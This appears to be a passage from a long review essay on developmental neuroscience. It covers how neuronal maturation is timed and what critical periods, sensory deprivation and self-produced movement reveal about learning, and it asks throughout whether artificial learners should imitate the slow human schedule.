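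The transplanted young cells somehow made the host's old cells behave like young ones, although Zheng and colleagues had expected the transplanted cells to produce the plasticity directly. Closing one eye for a day weakened the responses of the host's own inhibitory cells, as it does in a young mouse, but left those of the transplanted cells unchanged. That comparison used only a handful of transplanted cells, but two further experiments supported it. Silencing the transplanted cells did not stop the plasticity, and removing a certain receptor stopped it only when the receptor was removed from the host's cells. The transplanted cells also do not follow their own developmental schedule in every respect, since *Precocious deposition of perineuronal nets on Parvalbumin inhibitory neurons* describes nets forming around them unusually early in an adult brain.

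### The clock inside human neurons

Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues (2024) report in *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation* that mouse neurons grown from stem cells and transplanted into a mouse's brain became adult-like in four weeks, while human ones took nine months. Both kinds of cell had the same surroundings, so most of the difference must lie within the cells.

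To look for the cause, Ciceri and colleagues grew human cortical neurons that all formed at about the same time and followed them for 100 days. As the neurons matured, they made less of a group of proteins that control how tightly a cell packs its DNA. Tight packing keeps genes switched off. This control is called epigenetic because it changes how a cell uses its genes without changing the genes themselves. The researchers disabled 21 of the genes for these proteins, one at a time, and in 12 cases the neurons produced stronger spontaneous signals than untreated neurons of the same age.

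Next they used drugs to block some of these proteins for eight days in the cells that would later produce neurons, and washed the drugs out before any neurons had formed. The resulting neurons still matured faster. When the researchers blocked a protein called EZH2, maturation genes were about as active in neurons on day 35 of the experiment as in untreated neurons on day 50. A neuron therefore inherits much of its pace from the cell that produced it, before it sends or receives any signals. Mouse neurons have fewer copies of the instructions for making EZH2, and blocking it sped them up only slightly.

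Energy use also affects the pace. *Mitochondria metabolism sets the species-specific tempo of neuronal development* (Iwata, Casimir and colleagues, 2023) compared mouse and human mitochondria, the structures in a cell that use oxygen to release energy from food. They reached their mature form in three to four weeks in mouse neurons but took several months in human neurons. Two weeks into development, the mouse neurons could use oxygen more than ten times as fast as the human neurons.

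Iwata and colleagues then gave human neurons a drug and extra fatty acids to increase the activity of their mitochondria. At 24 days old, the treated neurons had branches as developed as those of untreated neurons at 58 days. They were also easier to excite and had more synapses. Slowing the mitochondria in mouse neurons slowed the neurons' growth. The researchers also genetically altered human neurons and transplanted them into newborn mice. Four weeks later, these neurons had branches that would normally take two to three months to grow, although nobody tested how well the neurons worked.

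Even the accelerated human neurons remained less mature than mouse neurons of the same age, so mitochondria cannot be all that sets the pace. The review *Old enough to be a model?* partly attributes the slower human pace to cells breaking down their proteins more slowly and taking longer to divide. *Combined small-molecule treatment accelerates maturation of human pluripotent stem cell-derived neurons* describes a mixture of drugs, some of which act on DNA packing, that also speeds maturation. In *Microglia Mitochondria Support Neuronal Maturation via Metabolic and Transcriptional Reprogramming*, human neurons shifted towards a more mature way of using energy within a week of receiving mitochondria from microglia, the brain's immune cells. Several processes therefore seem to limit the speed of development, so "clock" may be a misleading word. Signals from neighbouring cells and the network's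 own activity can also adjust that speed.

This cellular clock explains changes that take months more easily than changes that take decades. If a human neuron can become adult-like nine months after transplantation, something else must help explain why the cortex keeps changing into a person's twenties.

### From sensory to association cortex

The order in which regions mature may help set the pace of brain development. If rising inhibition opens a critical period in the visual cortex, a later rise in other regions might open their critical periods later. *The effective connectome over a century of human life* reports that inhibitory circuits mature quickly in sensory systems but take until adolescence in association areas, and its model of brain scans extends this maturation into young adulthood for some association areas. *In vivo whole-cortex marker of excitation-inhibition ratio indexes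 cortical maturation* found that the ratio of excitation to inhibition fell more in sensory areas than in association areas during youth. Together with the later myelin growth in association cortex, these findings suggest that association areas stay plastic for longer.

Sydnor's proposal of a single axis from sensory to association cortex has held up in new data, though the effects are modest. *Intrinsic timescale develops hierarchically from sensorimotor to association cortex in youth* (Shafiei, Bagautdinova and colleagues, 2026), a study Sydnor also worked on, measured how long each region's activity stays similar to its earlier activity. Longer times may help a region combine information. In two groups of 565 and 729 people aged 8 to 22, these times were longer at older ages in association areas and about the same at all ages in sensory and motor areas. But the correlation between a region's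 place on the axis and the size of its age effect was only 0.41 in one group and 0.19 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match. Age explained about 4% to 5% of the variation between people in their average time across the whole cortex. The study compared different people at different ages, and it measured activity, not how readily experience changes a circuit.

Nobody has shown that the association cortex has critical periods like the one in vision. Wang, Huilgol and colleagues (2026), in *Sensory-driven neural circuit maturation and implications for neurodevelopmental disorders*, note that studies of the prefrontal cortex use age ranges too broad to rule out a gradual change in its plasticity. Gorzek and Trachtenberg reject the idea of successive waves. They think the whole cortex starts learning as soon as sensory signals arrive, and that only the primary sensory areas stop. The scans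 of teenagers fit either view, because in both, association areas can remain plastic after sensory areas have settled.

The brain-imaging study *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) makes a strict bottom-up order less likely. Awake two-month-olds viewed pictures from 12 categories, such as animals and household objects, in a scanner. The researchers obtained usable data from 101 of them, and from 44 infants at nine months. For each brain region, they worked out which pictures produced similar patterns of activity and compared these similarities with those in adults.

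| Region | Match with adults at 2 months | Match with adults at 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Ventral visual cortex, which adults use to recognise things | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Parahippocampal cortex, a late stage of the ventral pathway | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Lateral occipitotemporal cortex, which also responds to objects | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In two-month-old infants, responses in the ventral visual cortex already differed by picture category, even after accounting for similarities in colour, size and shape. They also differed between living things and objects, months before infants' looking behaviour shows this distinction. Category responses in the lateral region lagged far behind, and poor signal did not explain the lag. This suggests that visual stages need not mature one after another, because the lateral region handles visual information before the last ventral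 stages and should have developed categories first.

The primary visual cortex was still the most adult-like region, which fits the general trend of brain areas maturing from sensory areas outward. A region can also be useful early and remain plastic for years. The ventral cortex seems to do this, since its separation of living things from objects grew much stronger by nine months. The study cannot show how the categories arose. An artificial network trained on images grouped the pictures in a similar way, so such categories could be learned from visual input, but two-month-olds might have had some of this structure before birth.

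Puberty might also affect when association areas develop. In the two groups that Shafiei and colleagues studied, the rate at which brain activity changed with age matched the sensory-to-association axis most closely at 14.6 years in one group and 12.8 in the other. Many people are going through puberty at those ages, so its hormones could be controlling the timing of development in these areas. The overlap in age is weak evidence, however, because teenagers' schooling and social lives change at the same time.

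### What a slow pace could be for

None of these mechanisms explains why the human pace is so slow. In a doctoral thesis on the mitochondrial work, Casimir (2024) gives the usual suggestion that longer critical periods help people acquire distinctively human abilities. In the mouse visual cortex, neurons that combine the two eyes' signals form continually during the critical period, and better-matched ones replace many of the early, poorly matched ones. A longer period could plausibly help by allowing more rounds of replacement.

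But a slow pace could also have evolved for reasons unrelated to learning, such as limiting how much energy the body needs at once. *Mitochondria in the Central Nervous System in Health and Disease* puts the brain's share of the body's resting energy use at more than 40% early in development, compared with nearly 20% in adults. Growing slowly would spread the energy demand over more years. This would explain a child's small body better than it would explain slow neurons, although extra fuel did speed up the human neurons in Iwata's experiments, which hints at a link. The energy demand does at least continue through childhood, unlike the limit on head size at birth.

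Slow development may also simply come with a long life. Critical periods last longer in longer-lived species, and Casimir notes that mammals with lower resting metabolic rates develop more slowly as embryos. Iwata and colleagues found signs that human neurons suffer less chemical damage from using oxygen than mouse neurons do. Less damage might be valuable in cells that have to last eighty years. A longer time for learning would then be a side effect, whether or not it was useful.

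Another possibility is that a more complex neuron takes longer to build. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes transplanted human neurons whose branches at first grew more slowly than those of chimpanzee neurons but ended up more complex. If the benefit comes only from the finished neuron, an engineer could give a network more complex units from the start and would have no reason to imitate the delay.

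Comparisons between species cannot distinguish between these explanations. Iwata and colleagues suggest using treatments like theirs to speed up or slow down neuron development, then measuring the effect on plasticity and brain function. A good experiment would slow neuron development in young mice and give some the usual amount of experience and others more. If slow development helps by allowing time for more experience, only the mice given extra experience should learn better than normal mice.

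## Children and animals whose timing was disturbed

A four-year-old has an older brain than a two-year-old and two more years of experience, so observing ordinary children cannot show which of the two a new ability depends on. Experiments and unusual childhoods sometimes separate brain age from experience. Some children go without sight or language for their first months or years, some are born months early, and some start over in a new language at three or four.

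### One closed eye

The mouse experiments on eye closure build on work in cats by the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. For *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure in kittens* (1970), they stitched one eye shut in cats of different ages and later recorded from the visual cortex. An eye can normally influence about 85% of the cells there, but an eye closed for the first three months of life influenced about 7%.

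Kittens became vulnerable to damage from having an eye closed quite suddenly, near the start of the fourth week after birth. For roughly the next two weeks, closing an eye for only six days did about as much damage as closing it for the first three months of life. This vulnerability disappeared by about the end of the third month, and closing an adult cat's eye for more than a year had no detectable effect. When the researchers reopened an eye after three months of closure, the cat regained some sight, but its cortex recovered very little even after five years.

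In his Nobel lecture, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, Wiesel (1981) reported that closing one eye changes the cortex more than closing both. When one eye is shut, the axons that carry the open eye's signals spread into space that the closed eye's axons would have occupied, so the damage comes partly from this spread and not only from the lost input. Wiesel also found that some of the circuitry, including cells that respond to both eyes, forms without any visual experience. Deprivation can therefore destroy circuitry that an animal already had, which a network with random starting weights lacks.

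Early in life, switching which eye is closed can reverse the takeover. In one monkey, the researchers closed the right eye at two days old, then at three weeks opened it and closed the left. Eight months later, nearly all the cells they recorded responded only to the right eye. A switch at one year old had no effect.

Plasticity declined gradually, starting at the input stage. When one eye was closed from about one year of age, the incoming axons no longer moved, but the responses of cells at later stages of the cortex still shifted towards the open eye. This fits Gorzek and Trachtenberg's view that the first stage of vision stabilizes while later connections keep changing with experience.

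### Babies born with cataracts

A dense cataract in a baby's eye has much the same effect as a stitched lid, since it lets in light but not shapes. Surgeons in rich countries usually remove it within months.

*Early visual experience and face processing* (Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues, 2001) tested 14 people whose cataracts had blocked patterned vision in both eyes for the first 62 to 187 days of life. All had since had at least nine years of sight. They saw two faces in quick succession and judged whether the faces were the same. Some pairs differed in the shape of the eyes and mouth, and others only in how far apart the features were. Guessing would give 50% correct answers.

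| Upright faces | Cataract patients | People of the same age with normal sight |
|---|---|---|
| Different features | 80% correct | 79% correct |
| Different spacing | 62% correct | 81% correct |

Neither the length of the blindness nor the sharpness of a patient's later sight predicted the score. Sensitivity to spacing takes ten years or more to mature, so a few months without vision damaged an ability that normal children mostly acquire much later. The patients' later years of practice with faces did not make up for the damage.

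The deficit is narrow. Grady, Mondloch and colleagues (2014) note in *Early visual deprivation from congenital cataracts disrupts activity and functional connectivity* that patients born with cataracts judge spacing normally in houses, monkey faces and upside-down human faces, though they are poor at recognising famous people. In their own scans of ten adults, the patients used the same brain regions for faces as other people did, but with weaker activity and altered connections between regions. This is relevant to whether a machine would see faces as people do, but has little bearing on how widely it could reason.

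According to *Plasticity of the Dorsal “Spatial” Stream in Visually Deprived Individuals*, Ellemberg and colleagues studied whether the age at which people were blind affected their motion perception. They compared people who were blind for their first three to eight months with people who saw normally at first and lost their sight between 8 and 57 months. The early group was badly impaired at combining many small movements into one overall direction, while the later group kept the ability. Early sight seems to protect this skill against a later loss. Surgeons already operate early because the first weeks are important. *Congenital cataract in children* gives the recommended age for surgery as four to six weeks when one eye is affected and six to eight weeks when both are.

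Researchers can mistake a missing habit for a missing ability. People with normal sight make more mistakes about which hand felt a tap first when their hands are crossed, because they automatically relate touch to the space they see. People blind from birth don't have this trouble. In *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability*, Badde, Sourav and colleagues (2026) tested 19 people who were born with cataracts and had surgery at ages ranging from two months to 21 years. When the experimenters used only taps, crossing the hands made no difference to this group, as in people who are still blind. When the experimenters mixed in sounds from loudspeakers, which drew attention to outside space, crossing the hands impaired the group about as much as it impaired people with normal sight. They could relate touch to visual space but didn't do it by default. From the first experiment alone,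 researchers would have concluded that the ability itself needed early vision.

### Sight after years of blindness

In India, many children with treatable blindness wait years for an operation. Project Prakash finds and treats these children, and its scientists follow them as they learn to see. *Restoring Vision through “Project Prakash”* reports that the project had screened over 40,000 children and operated on more than 400. If vision could develop only on its normal timetable, the children should gain little from surgery.

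Patients who were blind from early in life can still gain a good deal of vision after surgery. Kalia, Lesmes and colleagues (2014), in *Development of pattern vision following early and extended blindness*, measured contrast sensitivity, the ability to pick out faint patterns. It improved after surgery, in some patients faster than in normal infants, regardless of the age at which sight began. But all these patients had missed the early months of sight, so the comparison shows that waiting a few more years made little difference, and does not show that the early months were unimportant.

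More complex abilities can develop too. *Development of Visual Memory Capacity Following Early-Onset and Extended Blindness* found that twelve people aged 8 to 22 had poor memory for pictures soon after surgery, but within a year performed about as well as other people with equally blurred sight. This is the right comparison because blurred pictures are harder to remember whatever the state of the brain.

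Recovery is uneven. *Learning to see after early and extended blindness*, a review of this research, reports that colour, flat shapes, telling faces from other objects and recognising the movement of living things hold up well, while contrast sensitivity, complex shapes and the detection of overall motion remain impaired. This is consistent with Kalia's results, because a patient's contrast sensitivity can improve quickly and still stop short of normal.

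Some late-sighted children follow another person's attention by watching the head turn and listening to the direction of the voice. *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* describes this as an alternative path to sharing attention. For the question here, it matters more that these children reach a normal result than how they reach it. But they had spent years touching, hearing and talking before they saw anything, and a network that starts from random weights has no such experience.

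### Babies born early

A baby born two months early starts seeing with a less mature brain. If an ability appears in these babies at the usual time after birth, experience probably drives it, but maturation is the more likely cause if the ability appears at the usual time after conception.

The onset of binocular vision depends on time since birth. In *Early-onset binocularity in preterm infants reveals experience-dependent visual development in humans*, Jandó and colleagues (2012) recorded brain responses to dot patterns that only a cortex combining both eyes' signals can distinguish. Preterm infants began to respond after about as many months of seeing as full-term infants, although their brains were younger. If brain maturation alone set the timing, the preterm infants would have begun to respond later after birth than the full-term infants.

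Infants' tuning to speech follows a different pattern. Young infants can distinguish speech sounds from many languages, but full-term infants lose much of their sensitivity to foreign ones by 12 months. According to *Linking prenatal experience to the emerging musical mind*, Peña and colleagues found that preterm infants did not show this loss until 15 months, although their hearing and general health had tested normal. *Decreased Right Temporal Activation and Increased Interhemispheric Connectivity in Response to Speech in Preterm Infants at Term-Equivalent Age* describes an earlier study by Peña's group with a similar result. Full-term infants' brain activity distinguished their own language from a rhythmically similar one at six months. In infants born about three months early, it did so at nine months, so three extra months of listening had not made the distinction appear sooner.

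This looks like a clock, but hearing is not fully comparable to vision, because a fetus sees no patterns but hears muffled speech, including its rhythm, in the last months of pregnancy. Full-term and preterm infants of the same age since conception may therefore have heard similar amounts of their language's rhythm. The later narrowing for individual speech sounds is better evidence for a clock, since the womb filters out much of the detail that distinguishes them. But prematurity itself may cause some of the delay in that narrowing, because preterm children as a group are also behind in vocabulary and grammar at age two.

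Early birth also affects some visual abilities differently from others. *The visual function assessment* found that preterm infants at 35 weeks after conception already moved their eyes and followed objects better than full-term newborns. But their ability to distinguish stripes was more mature at the normal time of birth, as it was in full-term infants. Practice seems to improve eye movements before the cortex is ready to benefit in other ways.

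Seeing too early can also do harm. In ferrets, normal development starts with spontaneous activity and only later involves patterned sight. *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex* found that neurons in the visual cortex developed abnormally when ferrets saw patterns too soon. This supports Smith and Gasser's point, from kittens and owls, that an animal's brain depends on the order of development it evolved with. Early sight does not necessarily harm every preterm baby, though. Those with normal visual tests as newborns had normal vision a year after their due date, apart from the attention problems common in the preterm group.

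### A first language learned late

About 90% to 95% of deaf children have hearing parents, according to *The impact of early language exposure on the neural system supporting language in deaf and hearing adults*. Most of these parents do not sign, and lip-reading gives a child only part of a spoken language. Many deaf children therefore first encounter a fully accessible language at school or later.

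*American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills Are Influenced by Early Acquisition and Age of Entry to Signing Schools for the Deaf* summarises the best-known evidence, the psychologist Elissa Newport's study of 30 deaf adults. All had used American Sign Language every day for at least 30 years, so lack of practice could not explain much of the difference between them. Everyone understood basic word order almost perfectly. But people who had started after the age of 12 often left out or misused the smaller parts of signs that carry grammatical meaning, and even those who had started at four to six did worse with these parts than people who had signed from birth.

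An early first language also helps with later ones. *The influence of language deprivation in early childhood on L2 processing* describes Mayberry and Lock's comparison of three groups who had learned English as a second language. Deaf people who had signed from birth did as well as hearing people who had spoken another language from birth. Deaf people who were first exposed to sign language late did significantly worse than both. It made no difference whether the early language was signed or spoken, so the benefit must come from something more abstract than practice with particular sounds or gestures.

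This is the strongest case in the section that an early start affects later learning in general, or at least later language learning. The effect might extend beyond language, since the work that summarises Newport also linked early exposure to sign language with reasoning by analogy, which intelligence tests often include. But a child without an accessible language misses conversation, stories and much of what school teaches, so poorer reasoning could come from years of missing information rather than from the end of a sensitive period.

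### Starting over in a new language

International adoption provides the reverse case. A preschooler adopted into a family that speaks only English has to learn English much as a baby does, from ordinary talk at home, but with an older brain. If babies start with single words because their brains can't yet handle sentences, the preschooler should skip that stage.

In *Starting Over*, Snedeker, Geren and Shafto (2007) studied 27 preschoolers whom American families had adopted from China 3 to 18 months earlier, and compared them with English-speaking infants who knew a similar number of words. The adopted children went through the same stages as infants, but much faster. Their early vocabularies consisted largely of nouns, and their sentences were short and left out word endings and small grammatical words. They began to use more verbs and longer sentences as their vocabularies grew.

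If learners of different ages learn things in the same order, that order probably comes from the problem being learned. A child can often work out a noun such as "dog" by seeing what an adult is looking at. A verb such as "give" is harder to guess from the scene alone, but much easier for a child who already knows the words for the giver and the gift. Learning grammatical words depends on knowing something about both nouns and verbs. Any learner that gets language from this kind of evidence, including a machine, would tend to learn it in roughly this order without anybody arranging it.

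Maturation still explains some of the order in which children learn words. Snedeker and colleagues tracked adopted infants and preschoolers for a year in a follow-up study, *Disentangling the effects of cognitive development and linguistic expertise* (2012). The preschoolers learned words about the past and future, and adjectives for behaviour and feelings, at an earlier stage than the infants did. Learning those words seems to require ideas that babies do not yet have. Studying adopted children cannot show whether the ideas require an older brain or only more experience, because the preschoolers had both. The preschoolers had also already learned one language, which may be why they were so fast.

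The language that adopted children learned first does not disappear. *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees* measured the brain responses of adult adoptees to tones from their birth language and vowels from their adoptive one. Adoptees with stronger responses to the tones tended to have stronger responses to the vowels too. If the birth language had been blocking the adoptive one, stronger responses to the tones should have gone with weaker responses to the vowels.

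### Grammar and the age of seventeen

Almost everyone agrees that people who start a second language as adults end up with worse grammar, on average, than those who start as children, but this does not show when learning ability declines. Suppose the ability collapsed at 15 and mastery took ten years. Someone who began at six would have only nine years and would fall short of mastery, so a researcher who looked only at final results would wrongly conclude that learning ability had started to fall in early childhood.

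To separate the two, Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, needed an enormous sample, and got one by putting a ten-minute grammar quiz online that guessed each person's native language and dialect. They analysed 669,498 people. Their model treats learning as gradual progress towards full knowledge:

share of grammar known = 1 − e^(−total learning)

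Total learning is the learning rate at each age multiplied by how much English the person was getting, summed over every year since they started. With an invented learning rate of 0.1 a year that halves at age 17.4, someone who began at 5 has had the equivalent of 21.2 years at the full rate after 30 years, and knows 88% of the grammar. Someone who began at 20 has had the equivalent of 15 such years after the same time, and knows 78%.

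In the version that best fitted the real data, the learning rate stayed constant until age 17.4 and then declined. This version explained 89% of the variation in the performance curves, against 66% for a model in which the rate never changed. Because grammar takes so long to learn, people still had to start by about age 10 to 12 to end up close to native speakers. Native speakers kept improving slightly until about age 30.

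Even a sample this large does not settle whether there is a sharp break. Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, added more people, fitted a more flexible curve and again found a drop, at 17.9 to 18.3 years depending on the analysis. But van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, fitted the original data separately for each type of learner. A smooth decline fitted better for native speakers, bilinguals and people who moved to an English-speaking country early. They found a break, at about 19, only for late movers and people who learned English abroad, and they attribute it to leaving school.

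The separate fits are more convincing, because a single curve fitted to everyone can make a change in some people's circumstances look like a change in everyone's brain. Tenenbaum himself said in MIT News' *Cognitive scientists define critical period for learning language* that the change could be biological, or could come from leaving home, starting work or specialising at university.

The comparison with deaf late learners is more informative than the exact age of the decline. A child who already speaks Finnish and starts learning English at eight in an English-speaking country can become nearly as good as someone who heard English from birth. But a deaf child who has little language of any kind before starting sign language at five does not fully catch up with native signers. The comparison is rough because the tests and languages differ, but it suggests that earlier experience of language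 matters more than the age at which someone starts learning a particular language.

### The Bucharest foster-care trial

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project comes closest to an experiment on general intelligence. Its researchers recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from six Romanian institutions, where children had little individual care or stimulation. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how they drew names from a hat to decide which children would move to trained foster families and which would stay. They also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

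*Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment* reports that at 54 months, children assigned to foster care had better cognitive scores than those assigned to stay in institutions, though still lower scores than family-reared children. Because the children were assigned at random, the benefit must come from the change of care. The trial may understate the benefit, since the researchers did not stop children in the institutional group from leaving, and *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression and social problems* reports that many later did.

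The children placed youngest benefited most. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* lists the age before which placement had its greatest effect on each outcome, including these:

| Outcome | Placement helped most before |
|---|---|
| Speaking and understanding language | 15 months |
| Social skills at 8, as rated by teachers | 20 months |
| IQ at 54 months | 24 months |
| Reading | 24 months |
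| Secure attachment to a caregiver | 24 months |

Brain activity followed a similar pattern. *Timing of Intervention Affects Brain Electrical Activity in Children Exposed to Severe Psychosocial Neglect* found that at age eight, children placed before their second birthday had levels of one brain rhythm associated with alertness close to those of family-reared children.

The evidence for these ages is much weaker than the evidence that foster care helps. The trial randomized whether a child moved to foster care, but not the age at which the child moved. A child placed at 28 months had also spent more months in an institution than one placed at 14, and according to *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression*, studies of this kind can hardly separate the timing of deprivation from its length. The trial also included nobody older than 31 months at the start, so it could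 not have found a cut-off at four or five years. The 24-month figure for IQ is better evidence for a benefit of earlier placement than for a window for intelligence that closes at that age.

### Clock or experience, one skill or many

Few of these findings favour a pure clock. More often, age limits how much a circuit can change, while experience determines what it becomes.

| Finding | What seems to set the timing | What it affects |
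|---|---|---|
| One closed eye in kittens and monkeys | Age sets the limit, experience the result | Sight through one eye |
| Face spacing after early cataracts | Experience in the first months | One part of face recognition |
| Contrast sensitivity after late surgery | Mostly experience | Basic vision |
| Binocular vision in preterm infants | Experience since birth | One part of vision |
| Speech-sound tuning in preterm infants | Probably a clock | Hearing foreign speech sounds |
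| Late first language | Early experience, with an unexplained age limit | Grammar, later languages, possibly reasoning |
| Order of language stages in adopted children | Mostly the learning problem | Early language |
| Decline in grammar learning near 18 | Disputed, perhaps leaving school | Grammar |
| Foster care in Bucharest | Experience, with age and length of neglect mixed | IQ, language, social skills |

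The clearest age limits affect single skills, mostly early stages of perception. Only the studies of late first language and the Bucharest trial come close to testing general intelligence, and the children in both lacked the material it works with, such as words, explanations and other people's attention. No comparable study has given children rich experience at every age and disturbed only the timing of their brain development.

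### From deprivation to necessity

A child who misses early input can suffer lasting harm, but this shows only that the input must arrive while the window is open, not that intelligence requires the window. An engineer could produce a similar effect in an image network by lowering the learning rate almost to zero halfway through training and withholding every picture of a face until then. The network would stay bad at faces however many it saw afterwards. It needed to see faces before the learning rate fell, but that doesn't suggest the fall was useful. If the rate had stayed high, the network could have learned faces late.

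Deprivation studies show that a brain needs certain input before its plasticity declines. A learner that stays plastic might not need that input early, or need a sensitive period at all.

Closing a window might still help by protecting what a brain has already learned, and the adoptees' surviving response to their birth language is a hint of this. It might also give later stages a stable input to build on. But studies that withhold experience can't show either benefit, because the evidence would have to come from a learner that received normal experience while its windows stayed open.

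In the enzyme and cell-transplant experiments, biologists reopened a window in adult animals, but they mostly measured the balance between the two eyes. A more direct test would keep several windows open from infancy in animals with normal sight, hearing and company, then compare their perception, memory and problem-solving as adults with those of ordinary adults. If these animals learned new things easily but kept forgetting old ones, engineers would have a reason to copy the closing of windows or find another way to protect old skills.

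## Whether learning depends on the growing body

Smith and Gasser want engineers to imitate the way a baby's abilities arrive one after another, from looking to reaching to walking. Their proposal combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that having a body helps learning, because eyes, skin and muscles turn the world into signals that are easier to learn from. The second is that acting helps, because a learner who moves or chooses where to go learns more than one who only watches. The third is that it helps for the body to gain its abilities gradually and in a certain order. A robot with an adult body from its first day could benefit from having a body and from acting, but not from gradual growth.

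### Walking and riding

In the best-known experiment on whether learning requires action, published in 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other along, so both saw much the same things. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass-topped table with a pattern just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other. The walkers could tell the shallow side from the apparent drop, but the passengers showed no sign of doing so. In a follow-up study, kittens used one eye while walking and the other while riding. They passed the test with the eye they had used for walking and failed it with the other, so riding had not simply made them too timid to respond.

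Other laboratories had trouble repeating the carousel result, and a 1988 experiment by Richard Walk and colleagues suggests why. Walk's team gave some passive kittens toy racing cars to watch. These kittens learned to see the drop without walking, while kittens that had as much light but nothing interesting to look at did not. The passive kittens in the original carousel experiment may have lacked a reason to pay attention.

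*The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar result in children aged four to six. The children learned where objects were in a large room in one of four ways: walking freely, walking while an adult led them, riding in a wheelchair, or riding while telling the adult where to go. Those who walked freely and those who gave directions were best at finding the objects later. The benefit came from deciding where to go, whether or not the children walked. A machine could get this benefit without a body, since a program that chooses which web page to read next also decides what it learns from.

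In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern doubts that children's choices explain why they learn from so little data, because they often choose badly. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game almost at random. This is a fair objection to the idea that children seek out the most informative examples, but a crawling baby may not need to choose well, because moving around a house makes some useful experiences almost inevitable.

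### Heights and hidden toys

Babies can see depth before heights bother them. When an adult lowers a six-month-old towards the shallow side of a visual cliff, a glass-covered table with an apparent drop on one side, the baby puts out both hands to land. The baby doesn't do this over the deep side, and lands happily on the glass. Mothers report that babies start to avoid drops two to four weeks after they begin to crawl. Babies don't seem to learn this from falling, since those who have fallen more often are hardly more cautious.

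To test whether moving around makes babies wary of heights, researchers randomly assigned babies who could not yet crawl either to practise driving a small motorised cart with a joystick or to get no such practice. Afterwards, the drivers' heart rates differed more between the deep and shallow sides than the other babies' did. Anderson and colleagues trace this to balance. A baby moving forward sees the surroundings stream past at the edges of view and learns to use that movement to stay steady. At a drop, almost nothing nearby streams past, so the baby suddenly feels unstable. In a room with sliding walls, the drivers swayed with the walls more than the other babies did, and driving made babies warier of heights only to the extent that it increased this swaying.

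Random assignment makes this the best evidence that acting changes how a child perceives the world. The drivers also gained the new response before they could crawl, which is the usual bodily milestone for it. But moving is not the only way to gain it, since some babies who had never moved around by themselves already responded to the sliding walls, and they too showed signs of wariness.

The search for hidden toys, which Smith and Gasser used as evidence, shows large differences but gives weaker proof of cause. Anderson and colleagues bring together these results:

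| Infants and task | Correct searches without independent movement | Correct searches with it |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 months old; the toy moves to a second hiding place, with a three-second delay | 13% | 76%, after at least nine weeks of crawling or using a wheeled walker |
| About 7.5 months old; the experimenter moves the infant to the other side of the table | 25% | 72%, after about seven weeks of crawling |
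| Seven infants with spina bifida, a spinal condition that delays movement; the toy is in one of two places | 14% | 64%, after they began to crawl |

Researchers did not assign infants at random in these studies, so those who moved early may have differed in other ways. But crawlers did no better than the others when the experimenter turned the table instead of moving the infant, which suggests that experience matters more here than general maturity. Crawling seems to teach babies to keep track of places as they move, a much narrower benefit than greater intelligence. Babies who dragged themselves along on their bellies showed no benefit, perhaps because the effort left them little attention for their surroundings.

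### Starting late

Infants who begin to move around late seem to gain no less from it, though they should gain less if the growth schedule mattered. In unpublished data from 1997, infants in Beijing who began two to four months later than is usual in North America were poor at finding hidden toys at first, but improved with experience whatever age they had started. Seven infants with spina bifida began crawling at 19.6 months on average, and still became markedly better at following a pointing finger and at using the sight of moving walls to keep their balance.

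The long-term evidence is mixed. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière (2014), in *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition*, report that Dutch children who walked earlier were better at talking about places and directions at 32 months. But the amount children explored, not the age at which they first moved independently, predicted their spatial memory at four and six. A study they cite found that early movers had better visual and spatial memory far into adulthood, though this correlation may reflect other advantages early movers had. Experiments in the 1930s did not confirm that babies who were ahead in movement became more intelligent, but Anderson and colleagues consider those tests too broad to be informative.

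These studies support the claim that acting helps with particular skills, but not that it has to begin at a particular age. They provide less evidence about order, because nearly all of these infants could look and reach before they could move around. Smith and Gasser's prediction that a baby who could do everything from birth would be less intelligent at two remains untested. The cart experiment gave babies one ability only a short time early, and they benefited.

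### Twitches and the map of the body

The body also provides information before an animal can move with much control. In newborn rats, the brainstem makes the limbs twitch during sleep, and sensors in the moving limb send signals back to the brain. *Gating of reafference in the external cuneate nucleus during self-generated movements* reports recordings from the forelimb area of the cortex in six rats aged 8 to 10 days. Bursts of activity followed twitches by about a tenth of a second but were almost absent during waking movements.

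In rats aged 8 to 12 days, the motor cortex receives sensory signals from the limbs but does not yet control them. *Developmental 'awakening' of primary motor cortex to the sensory consequences of movement* recorded 757 neurons at these ages. None fired before a movement, as a neuron that caused the movement would. From day 11, the neurons also began to respond to movements made while awake. According to *Activity in developing prefrontal cortex is shaped by sleep and sensory experience*, the map that later controls movement builds on this earlier sensory map.

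A twitch during sleep may be easier to learn from than a waking movement. *Motor cortex activity during sleep and wake movements sharpens across development* points out that waking movements use many muscles at once, while twitches do not. If one paw jerks while the rest of the body is still, the brain can more easily work out which signals come from that paw. Human infants also twitch in their sleep, and *Do twitching and twitch-spindle coupling differ between N2 and N3 sleep* describes twitches as likely to refine the circuits for sensing and movement.

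Signals from twitches likely help form the body map in the cortex, but recordings show only that the signals arrive there, not that the map needs them. When experimenters prevent embryos from moving, the nervous system develops abnormally, but so do the bones and muscles, so the missing signals may not be the cause. Either way, a robot could make a similar map by moving one joint at a time and recording which sensors respond. It could do this with an adult body, and repeat the process after an engineer replaced an arm.

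### Chicks and simulated views

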